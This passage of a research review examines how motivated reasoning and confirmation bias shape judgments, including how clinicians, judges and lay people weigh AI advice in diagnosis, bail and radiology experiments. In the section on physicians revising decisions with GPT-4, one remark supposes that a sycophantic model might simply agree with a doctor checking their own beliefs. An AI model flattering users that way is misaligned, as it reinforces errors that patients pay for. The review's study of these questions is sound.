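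Sixty-four percent of the prosecution interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence interns. On average, the prosecution interns put the chance of guilt at 66%, and the defence interns put it at 50%. Both groups had lowered their ratings of the other side's evidence but hardly changed their ratings of their own side's. On a scale from −500 to 500, prosecution interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by an average of 125 points, and defence interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for guilt by an average of 55.

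Changes in the students' ratings statistically accounted for the gap in predictions, while differences in which evidence they looked up did not explain it. But the students gave their final ratings after making their predictions, so some of the change may have been justification after the fact.

In a second experiment with 92 students, Engel and Glöckner raised the prize to €100, paid in one case out of ten. The gap was 16 percentage points, although the statistical evidence was weaker with fewer participants. In both experiments, only the half of the students who predicted faster showed a clear bias. Taking longer may have reduced the bias, or less biased students may have found the prediction harder.

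Evidence is mixed on whether professional experience protects people from these effects. Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, found coherence shifts in mock jurors but not in practising public defenders. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, reported that arguing for a side affected lawyers as well as novices. Engel and Glöckner cite work showing that coherence shifts fade with time, so waiting may help, though it is little use to a judge who must rule the same day.

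### Doctors with a leading diagnosis

In medicine, researchers use the term information distortion for a similar effect, where people change how they evaluate new information so that it supports an emerging belief. Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009), in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, gave 84 family doctors a case with some features of a heart problem, some of a muscle or joint problem, and one ambiguous feature. The heart problem could have been fatal, so the doctors should have considered it, but 47 of them (56%) gave only the muscle or joint diagnosis. That figure alone doesn't show distortion, because a doctor could weigh every symptom fairly and still think the heart problem unlikely.

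Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) tested for distortion more directly in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*. In the main group, 102 physicians read three cases, each with two competing diagnoses and opening information that favoured one of them. The physicians then saw a series of neutral findings and rated how far each supported one diagnosis over the other. Their ratings leaned towards the leading diagnosis, although they should have rated each neutral finding the same way whichever diagnosis was ahead.

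In *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014) found a small effect, which they describe as among the lowest levels of distortion in the literature. But small distortions can add up. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that a cough is viral. She then reads five neutral findings, and treats each one as 1.2 times as likely if the cough is viral as if it isn't. She ends up 85% sure, when her estimate should have stayed at 70%.

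It is harder to say how often distortion leads to a wrong diagnosis in practice. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016), in *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, noted that nobody had yet investigated this role. The physicians were also reading short written cases and rating every finding numerically, which doctors don't do on a ward. Having to rate a neutral finding might make them more careful, or lead them to see meaning in something they would normally ignore. The mock trials have the same weakness. Their participants, like the physicians who rated neutral findings, also worked from a fixed set of facts, so they could not ask a follow-up question that might have corrected their first impression.

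### When people want a particular answer

The students judging the Quest case had nothing to gain from either verdict, and the physicians had no stake in their fictional patients. People can therefore reweigh evidence without wanting a particular outcome. When they do have a preference, it adds to a process that already makes their beliefs more consistent with one another.

Simon and Read describe two experiments in which researchers created a preference for one conclusion. Participants judged whether a student named Debbie Miller had cheated in an exam. In the first experiment, half of them learned that a drunk driver had killed her brother. This group felt more sympathy for her, thought her more likely to be innocent and interpreted the facts more favourably to her. Because the researchers decided who learned about the brother, participants' existing beliefs are unlikely to explain these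 differences.

In the second experiment, half the participants learned that cheating was widespread and was hurting the university and other students. They became more motivated to side with the university, and their judgments moved against Miller. This result is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, because widespread cheating is also a legitimate reason to suspect any one student.

In Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people need a case that would persuade a neutral observer, so they need grounds for rejecting unwelcome evidence, which faults in that evidence can provide. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, which Simon and Read review, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. The experimenters varied which research method went with which finding,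 so that differences in quality could not explain the results. Participants judged the study that agreed with them convincing and well done, and the other unconvincing and poorly done. By the end, both groups held more extreme views.

Someone with good grounds for a belief may reasonably doubt a study that contradicts it. Becoming more extreme is harder to defend, because participants used their belief to grade the studies and then used those grades to strengthen the belief. But the experiment cannot separate motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, since people with strong views on the death penalty usually believe they are right and also want to believe it. Simon and Read classify the result as confirmation bias.

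### Does ability make it worse?

If people reject unwelcome findings by looking for faults, those who are better at finding faults might be more biased. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2017, and the effect became known as motivated numeracy (numeracy is skill with numbers). Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, used similar problems, including this one about a skin cream:

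| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 25 | 7 |
| Did not use it | 32 | 18 |

The rash improved in 78% of people who used the cream and 64% of those who didn't, so the data favour the cream. More non-users than users improved, but only because there were more non-users.

In Kahan's experiment, more numerate people did better on a skin-cream problem. But when the problem was about gun laws and crime, their answers followed their political views more closely than less numerate people's answers did. Kahan and colleagues suggested that numerate people accept a quick, wrong answer if they like it and do the arithmetic only if they don't. Kahan and others later found much the same pattern in a replication with a large online sample.

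Baker and colleagues gave 1,202 people six problems, four of them on political topics. Participants were more likely to get a problem right if the answer suited their politics, but this advantage was no larger among more numerate participants, who were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics.

This is only a partial test of Kahan's explanation. In his problems, the obvious shortcuts always gave the wrong answer, so people needed arithmetic to find the right one. Baker and colleagues, through an oversight, used only problems that one shortcut answered correctly. They also point out that a partisan answer doesn't prove a motive. People asked what a table shows about gun laws may answer with what they believe about gun laws overall.

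The effect of reasoning ability may depend on the topic. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, surveyed people in Austria, Germany and the UK, who judged news items about immigration, climate change, inequality and science and took a short reasoning test. For each item, participants then saw an informative but sometimes wrong report and could change their answer. The researchers measured motivated reasoning as the gap in accuracy between items where the right answer suited a person's views and items where it did not.

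Across all topics, people with more education or higher test scores were more accurate on both kinds of item, but the gap between the two was about as large as everyone else's. On science, the gap was wider among people with more education. People with higher test scores were also more likely to stick to an answer that suited their views after the report contradicted it. Cefala and colleagues found that people with higher ability had stronger opinions on science but not on the other topics, which could explain why science differed. An honest reasoner with a strong prior could show the same pattern. The researchers suggest that deep expertise could also strengthen people's motives to reach certain conclusions, but their participants were members of the public.

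## Whether people favour AI advice that suits them: controlled experiments

People are more willing to accept an AI system's advice when it agrees with them. Experimenters have found this among police officers, mental-health professionals and the public. The finding isn't enough to show motivated reasoning, because prior beliefs can have the same effect. Fewer experiments give people a reason to want particular advice, and their results are mixed.

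### Advice that agrees with a first judgement

*‘Just like I thought’* tested whether Dutch police officers show automation bias or confirmation bias when given AI recommendations. The officers saw recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, and they trusted and followed those that matched their professional intuition more than those that did not. This fits confirmation bias, because officers who simply deferred to the system would have treated both kinds alike.

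In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) asked mental-health professionals and psychology students to assess descriptions of patients and showed them recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the advice more when it agreed with their own first diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were also more sceptical when the system disagreed with them.

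The results of both experiments were attributed to confirmation bias, but a good Bayesian would behave similarly. Suppose a patient has one of two disorders, and a psychologist is 80% sure which one. She thinks the AI is equally likely to be a good system, which is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, which is right half the time. If it agrees with her, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is the good system from 50% to 60%. If it disagrees, she should lower her estimate to 34%. An expert who is 95% sure of the diagnosis should lower it to 22%. Greater scepticism among experts is therefore reasonable if they are more accurate, although claiming expertise doesn't guarantee that. Neither experiment included a test like Thaler's, in which a Bayesian would have trusted welcome and unwelcome messages equally.

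In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) later measured how much each person's answers changed after AI advice. They asked 81 members of the public to read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each one, participants chose among three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then did both again after an AI voice recommended a diagnosis and briefly explained it. The researchers had scripted the voice to agree with the participant's first choice in four cases and disagree in the other four.

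| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials in which the participant changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence (7-point scale) | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Participants gave up their first answer almost half the time, so they were not clinging to it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take this switching as a sign of automation bias. But they argue that deference can't explain the confidence ratings, because someone equally open to both kinds of advice would lose about as much confidence when the advice disagreed with them as they gained when it agreed.

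This doesn't follow for people who switched, because their second rating refers to a new diagnosis. Suppose someone gives the three diagnoses chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and believes the AI picks the right one 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If the AI picks her first choice, she should become 82% sure of it. If it picks her second choice, she should switch and be 67% sure of the new diagnosis, compared with the 50% she gave her original one. The participants who switched became slightly more confident, by 0.24 points.

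The participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI disagreed provide better evidence of confirmation bias. Their confidence fell by only 0.36 points, much less than confidence rose when the AI agreed. But some may have kept their diagnosis because they had a low opinion of the AI, and so had no reason to become much less confident. The researchers also didn't score the diagnoses for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether switching was a mistake.

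Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found a very different pattern when they paid people for accurate estimates. In each of 160 rounds, 377 Americans looked at a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. They changed their estimates most when they were confident and the AI contradicted them. When they were confident and the AI agreed, they hardly changed their estimates. On average, an "over 21" message had no effect once people put the probability above 62%.

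That is hard to reconcile with a simple confirmation bias, which should make people discount contradiction. It doesn't fit Bayes' rule well either. If the message has a likelihood ratio of 2, someone at 50% should move 17 percentage points, while someone who is 95% sure and hears the opposite should move only about five. Kovach and colleagues got a better fit from a model in which people treat "More likely Over 21" as a claim that the probability is above 50%. People who already agree don't need to change their estimate. People who disagree move part of the way towards 50%, so someone at 5% moves further than someone at 40%. On average, this model predicted participants' estimates better than a weighted version of Bayes' rule like the one Agarwal and colleagues fitted to radiologists.

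Two differences between the experiments might explain why agreement raised confidence in the diagnosis experiment but not in the age experiment. The voice in the diagnosis experiment explained its recommendation, which could have given participants new grounds for their first choice, whereas the age message gave no reasons. Participants in the diagnosis experiment also rated their confidence on a 7-point scale with no penalty for overstating it, while those in the age experiment could lose money by overstating theirs. Neither group had a stake in which answer was right, unlike people checking their own symptoms, who might cling to a reassuring diagnosis or defer to the AI out of fear.

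People who can look for more evidence don't always correct a wrong first impression. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI model was usually but not always right. In one of their two studies, participants read long answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then researched the questions online. Afterwards they were more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. They had no obvious reason to want the model to be right, so it is more likely that they simply expected it to be. Some may also have found web pages with the same mistakes.

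In the other study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the same model, which was right on 75% of them. The questions required specialist knowledge, so most participants had little to weigh against the model's answers. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong but gave them no overall advantage.

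### Stereotypes and values

Experimenters can test for selective adherence by varying who the advice is about while keeping the advice the same. Researchers in the Netherlands did this by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

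The researchers then repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. The Dutch tax authority had recently faced a scandal for wrongly accusing thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that discriminated against minorities. This may have made the civil servants unusually alert to discrimination.

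Comparing an algorithm with an expert shows whether people defer more to machines, but people could still give both sources too much weight. The ethnicity result is also ambiguous, because the experiment can't separate belief in a stereotype from hostility towards the minority. Someone who believes the stereotype will find a prediction that matches it more plausible even if they don't want the teacher to fail, though the belief may be false and the decision unfair.

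People sometimes prefer an advisor who disagrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and UK, and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. Three AI advisors replied to each one. The researchers illustrate the replies with a parent who values family above success and has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children:

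- One advisor recommends keeping the family time because being present is how a parent cares for children.
- Another also recommends keeping the family time, but because it leaves the parent free for a bigger job offer later.
- The last recommends the promotion because the extra money will help the parent care for the family.

Participants most often wanted to ask the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite choice. They picked it 40% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than the advisor that agreed with their decision but not their values, and 8 points more often than the one that shared both.

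This may not be the reverse of selective adherence, though it looks like it. The researchers used the questionnaire to work out which option each person's values favoured, but people don't always want that option. A parent who puts family first but is tempted by the promotion might like the last advisor because it offers a family-minded reason to take the job. On Kunda's account, motivated reasoners look for this kind of justification. Participants were also choosing whom to ask, not whether to follow the advice, and someone may enjoy hearing a challenge and then ignore it.

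The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, where no advisor was a consistent favourite. Participants also rejected all the advisors more often as the AI gained control, from 12% of the time when they would only consult it to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

### Temptation and effort

Tests based on agreement or stereotypes don't separate what people believe from what they want, so a cleaner test gives people something to gain from using or ignoring advice. *Do People Willfully Ignore Decision Support?* did this with a knapsack problem, in which people choose which items to fit into a limited space to maximise total value. The problem is hard enough that a decision-support system could help, and the experiment tested whether people would avoid the system's information for either of two reasons.

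Participants did not ignore decision support when it might have suggested revising their first choice, so the experiment gives no sign that people avoid advice just to protect a choice they have already made. They did avoid information that could have tempted them to act selfishly. The researchers suggest a moral motive, that people avoided learning how to profit from a selfish choice in order to commit themselves to a more generous one, but they also discuss other explanations.

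People who want a moral excuse might seek out advice that lets them blame a selfish choice on the system. A doctor with no free beds, for example, could use a "clear" X-ray label in this way. The knapsack experiment doesn't rule this out, because it concerns whether people look at information, not how much weight they give it afterwards. Park and colleagues cite research suggesting that delegating a task to AI can shift accountability and affect how ethically people behave. But delegation differs from advice, because a person who receives advice still makes the final decision.

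A more ordinary motive is to avoid effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to correct any figure they marked as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong figures. Because the assignment was random, differences in prior belief are unlikely to explain the result.

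Accepting a wrong figure may still not be motivated reasoning, because a participant could notice the error and accept the figure anyway to finish sooner. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to record how likely participants thought the figure was to be right, as well as whether they accepted it. The distinction matters in a hospital because a doctor who knowingly takes a shortcut needs less work or more supervision, while one who has persuaded herself to trust the label may not realise anything is wrong.

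Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for good performance, which had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI and automation, surveyed a week before the task, predicted performance better than age or any other demographic factor. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts, who were more likely to accept them. This could mean that people give more weight to advice from a technology they like. But the researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics might also have been more careful in general.

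### Risk scores in simulated bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a court decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Between 2019 and 2021, several teams gave lay people the records of real defendants and measured how risk scores affected their judgments. These experiments are better evidence of how much weight people give to scores than of whether they favour scores that suit them, but some compare lenient with harsh advice or black with white defendants.

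Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, recruited 103 people, most of whom had served on a jury. Each participant predicted whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. After each prediction, they saw a computer program's answer and could change their own. They knew the program was right 68% of the time.

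Participants changed only 390 of 5,150 predictions (7.6%), partly because they already agreed with the program 72% of the time. Of these changes, 340 followed the program. Participants still gave its advice too little weight. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, but copying the program every time would have raised it to 68%.

The researchers concluded that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime. The published counts suggest this was because participants had many more opportunities to change their minds in that direction, rather than because they wished to be lenient or presumed innocence. Before seeing the advice, participants disagreed with 1,149 lenient predictions and only 309 harsh ones. After they saw it, disagreements fell by 18% for lenient predictions and 26% for harsh ones. Participants were therefore, if anything, more willing to give way to a harsh prediction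 when they disagreed with the program.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also tried to make participants more responsive to the program's advice. Paying people to follow the program worked, but paying them for accuracy or telling them after each case whether the defendant had reoffended did not. Each of these groups had only 20 people, so the experiments could have missed modest effects.

Anchoring could make people follow a score they neither want nor believe. An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards itself, even if it carries no information. In one test, researchers altered 40 defendants' scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument. Participants who saw scores lowered by three points rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.96 for those who saw scores raised by three points. But anyone who thinks a score is informative should move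 towards it, so this isn't clear evidence of anchoring. A better test would compare the effect of a score with that of a number people know to be random.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* found that lay participants did not anchor on an instrument's predictions. They also often predicted that someone would be arrested again while putting the chance well below 50%, perhaps because, like the radiologists, they considered a miss worse than a false alarm. A yes-or-no prediction can therefore misrepresent how likely a person thinks an outcome is.

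In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen found that participants' use of the scores raised their risk estimates more for black defendants than for white ones. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, also from 2019, tested several ways of presenting scores for bail and loans. Almost all of them made people's predictions more accurate, but racial bias appeared under every one. Participants also couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. As with the Dutch teachers, the bias could come from a belief about black defendants or from hostility towards them.

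### When a score changes what people care about

A score can also change a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a judge usually jails defendants whose risk of reoffending or missing court is above 50%. Seeing risk scores makes her think more about danger, so she lowers her threshold to 40%. She then jails a defendant with a 45% risk whom she would have released before. Her detention record would look the same if the score had instead raised her estimate for this defendant from 45% to 55%.

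*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to tell these two effects apart. Green and Chen recruited 2,140 Americans online and assigned about half to decide whether to jail or release defendants and the rest to approve or reject government loans for home improvements. Both decisions involve more than risk, since jailing people takes away their liberty and refusing loans withholds help from people on low incomes.

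Within each setting, Green and Chen randomly divided people into four groups. Two groups made decisions and two estimated risk. One group of each kind saw a score from 0% to 100%, without a recommendation. The researchers didn't ask anyone to do both tasks, because being asked about risk might itself make people think harder about it. Instead, they used the average estimate from one group to work out how risky each case would have seemed to the people making decisions. They could then compare decisions made with and without a score at the same level of perceived risk.

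In both settings, scores made people's risk estimates more accurate but also changed how they weighed risk when making decisions. Participants who saw scores became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk in the bail setting, and less willing to lend at every level of risk in the loan setting. Green and Chen used simulations to compare these results with what would have happened if scores had only improved people's estimates. In these simulations, the change in how people weighed risk increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% and reduced government aid by 8.3%.

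Participants had no stake in these outcomes, and the analysis allows for changes in their beliefs. The most natural explanation is that a score draws attention to what it measures. McLaughlin and Spiess predict a similar change in people's thresholds when they fear blame for overriding a recommendation, but this experiment involved no recommendation or blame.

A weakness of the method is that it infers what decision-makers believed from what other people estimated. If people think about risk differently when they make a decision than when they make an estimate, some of the apparent change in weight could be a change in belief. Lay participants might also respond more strongly than judges, who think about risk every day, but a judge who fears a newspaper story about a released defendant might respond even more strongly.

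### Judges and a defendant's wealth

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, tested 340 real judges. Each judge read about a man convicted of a drug offence and sentenced him to probation, jail or prison. In some versions he was a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school, and in others he was a computer technician with a degree. Half of the versions also included a risk assessment, which was the same for both men. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the study, gives the probability that a judge would send him to jail or prison:

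| | Poorer defendant | Wealthier defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The same risk assessment made judges harsher towards the poorer man and more lenient towards the wealthier one. Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty can make a defendant seem less to blame for a past crime, because he had fewer options, but more likely to commit another. The assessment may have shifted judges' attention from blame to risk. It may also have activated stereotypes that made an identical score seem more alarming for the poorer man.

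If the assessment only changed what judges paid attention to, they might have had the same beliefs about the two men before and after seeing it. If they read the score differently, the result is a form of selective adherence. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because, as Green and Chen point out, it recorded decisions but not estimates of risk. Judges might also have counted poverty twice. Some instruments already include education or the defendant's neighbourhood, so a judge who raises the risk again because a man is poor repeats evidence already in the score. This would be signal dependence neglect, which doesn't require any dislike of poor defendants.

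Using real judges removes one common objection to these experiments, but the decisions had no consequences. Skeem and colleagues chose a borderline case, where a defendant's wealth was most likely to make a difference, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real court, where judges have more information and meet the people involved. The judges also had none of the usual reasons to want a particular answer, such as concern about re-election, an overcrowded jail or what the defendant might do if released.

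## Clinicians given right and wrong AI advice: trials

In some trials, wrong advice from an AI system makes trained doctors less accurate, while in others doctors ignore a system that is more accurate than they are. The same way of weighing advice can produce both results, because the trials differ in how often the advice was wrong, what the clinicians knew about the system and what the researchers measured.

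### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences tested how doctors with AI training respond to bad advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 participants, all physicians registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

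Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources. Half of them, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, while the others received unaltered recommendations. Three physicians who did not know who had received which advice then graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

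Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is an average over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the group given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the cases where the advice was wrong. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of physicians in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

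The researchers also compared the diagnosis that each physician ranked first, and reported accuracy of 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative nine and a wrong one none. The percentages are therefore not the shares of physicians who got the diagnosis right, because a group could lose points for reasonable alternatives as well as for wrong diagnoses.

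Both groups had access to AI advice and had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none or whether the course helped. The researchers also did not record what the physicians thought before they consulted ChatGPT. A physician who recognised a disease and then dropped it because ChatGPT suggested another may have shown automation bias, but the trial can't distinguish that physician from one who had no diagnosis in mind and accepted ChatGPT's suggestion. Wrong advice led to worse answers than right advice did, but this would happen even if physicians weighed the advice perfectly. A later trial from Lahore, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy on 72 physicians.

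### Errors in reading images

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had already found larger effects among radiologists in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, appraises their experiment and eight other studies. In Dratsch's experiment, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

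| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions hurt every group, and the least experienced radiologists most. Radiologists also departed from about one right suggestion in five (middle column). On these figures, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of the 40 mammograms right, but would have got 70% right by copying every suggestion. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the 12 with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have got right alone.

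In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first without help. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again, this time when they could see an AI system's prediction. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' overall performance. But in about 7% of assessments, an expert gave up a correct answer made without AI and accepted the AI's wrong prediction. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, because people often give a different answer when they see the same image again. A second round without AI would have shown how often that happens.

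More experienced experts relied on the system less, as did those who had felt more confident when working alone. On average, the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, found a much larger benefit from a system they had built for lung disease. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without its help, at least four weeks apart. With the system, their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, a net gain of about 450 correct diagnoses out of 5,264.

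The pathologists also agreed with each other more when they had the system's help. This benefit is less certain, because people who all see the same advice will agree more even when the advice is wrong.

### Advice that clinicians don't use

Doctors can also gain very little from a good system. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians who could use the language model GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than those with only conventional resources. Sánchez gives the scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

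Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reports a similar result for 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. They classified images of skin lesions, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point. When they were wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer 10% of the time. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time.

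These dermatologists ignored most of the advice, but this did not help them tell good advice from bad. They gave up a right answer in 14.4% of the cases where the advice was wrong, which is more often than they gave up a wrong answer when the advice was right. By a separate measure, however, Küper found slightly stronger reliance on right advice than on wrong advice. More experienced dermatologists relied on the system less, while those more inclined to trust technology relied on it more.

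Physicians changed their minds more readily in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble and answered four questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, they got advice from GPT-4 and could revise what they had said. For two questions the researchers supplied a prepared response, and for the other two the physicians questioned the model themselves. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman reading the same script. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

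Much of the gain came from one question, on which only 12% of physicians initially chose the right answer, sending the patient to the emergency department. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians would have followed bad advice just as readily. Some physicians also used the chat to check what they already believed, for instance by asking whether they were right to rule out a particular drug, and a sycophantic model might simply agree.

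Clinicians can reject AI advice when it is bad enough. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician chose doses for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before and after seeing a recommendation supposedly from an AI system. For two of the patients, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low.

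Physicians said they would stop the system from giving its dose automatically for 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior opinion raises the figure for dangerous recommendations to 92%. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the dangerous doses were extreme, which may have made them easier to catch.

Participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) did much worse with subtler errors. This pilot study recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel that relied on self-reported qualifications. Each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model, 11 of them deliberately wrong. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones.

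After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points, so they could have noticed how often the system failed. They rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy, by about 0.8 points on a 7-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. Choudhury and colleagues did not ask participants for a diagnosis first or test whether they could make one. Some nurses may have accepted a wrong recommendation because they had nothing better to compare it with.

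### The radiologist experiment

These trials count how often people follow advice. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was designed to measure how much weight they give it. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists, about 60% of whom had used AI tools in radiology before, and gave them the chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which made four conditions:

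| | No clinical history | Clinical history |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| **AI** | X-ray and AI predictions | X-ray, history and AI predictions |

For each possible abnormality, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

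Most participants (159) read each patient's X-ray once, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the X-rays of the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier predictions. The remaining 35 read the X-rays of 50 patients first without AI and then with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare a radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without advice.

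Many lung conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital as the right answer. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of experts, who could be wrong. The results held up under other standards, including one limited to cases where the panel clearly favored one side.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Perfectly combining its predictions with a typical radiologist's own judgement would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their errors by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

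The gains and losses from AI advice cancel out in the average. Advice improved radiologists' assessments when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and worsened them when the AI was unsure. It also helped when the radiologists themselves were unsure, but did harm when they were already confident that there was no abnormality.

The two-weight formula fit best with a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own. This automation neglect should not do harm by itself, but the radiologists also ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, whereas someone who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them.

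To test this explanation, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by how a radiologist who ignored overlap would respond to the AI. They then checked how the radiologists' actual errors had changed, measured as the distance between their estimate and the panel's verdict.

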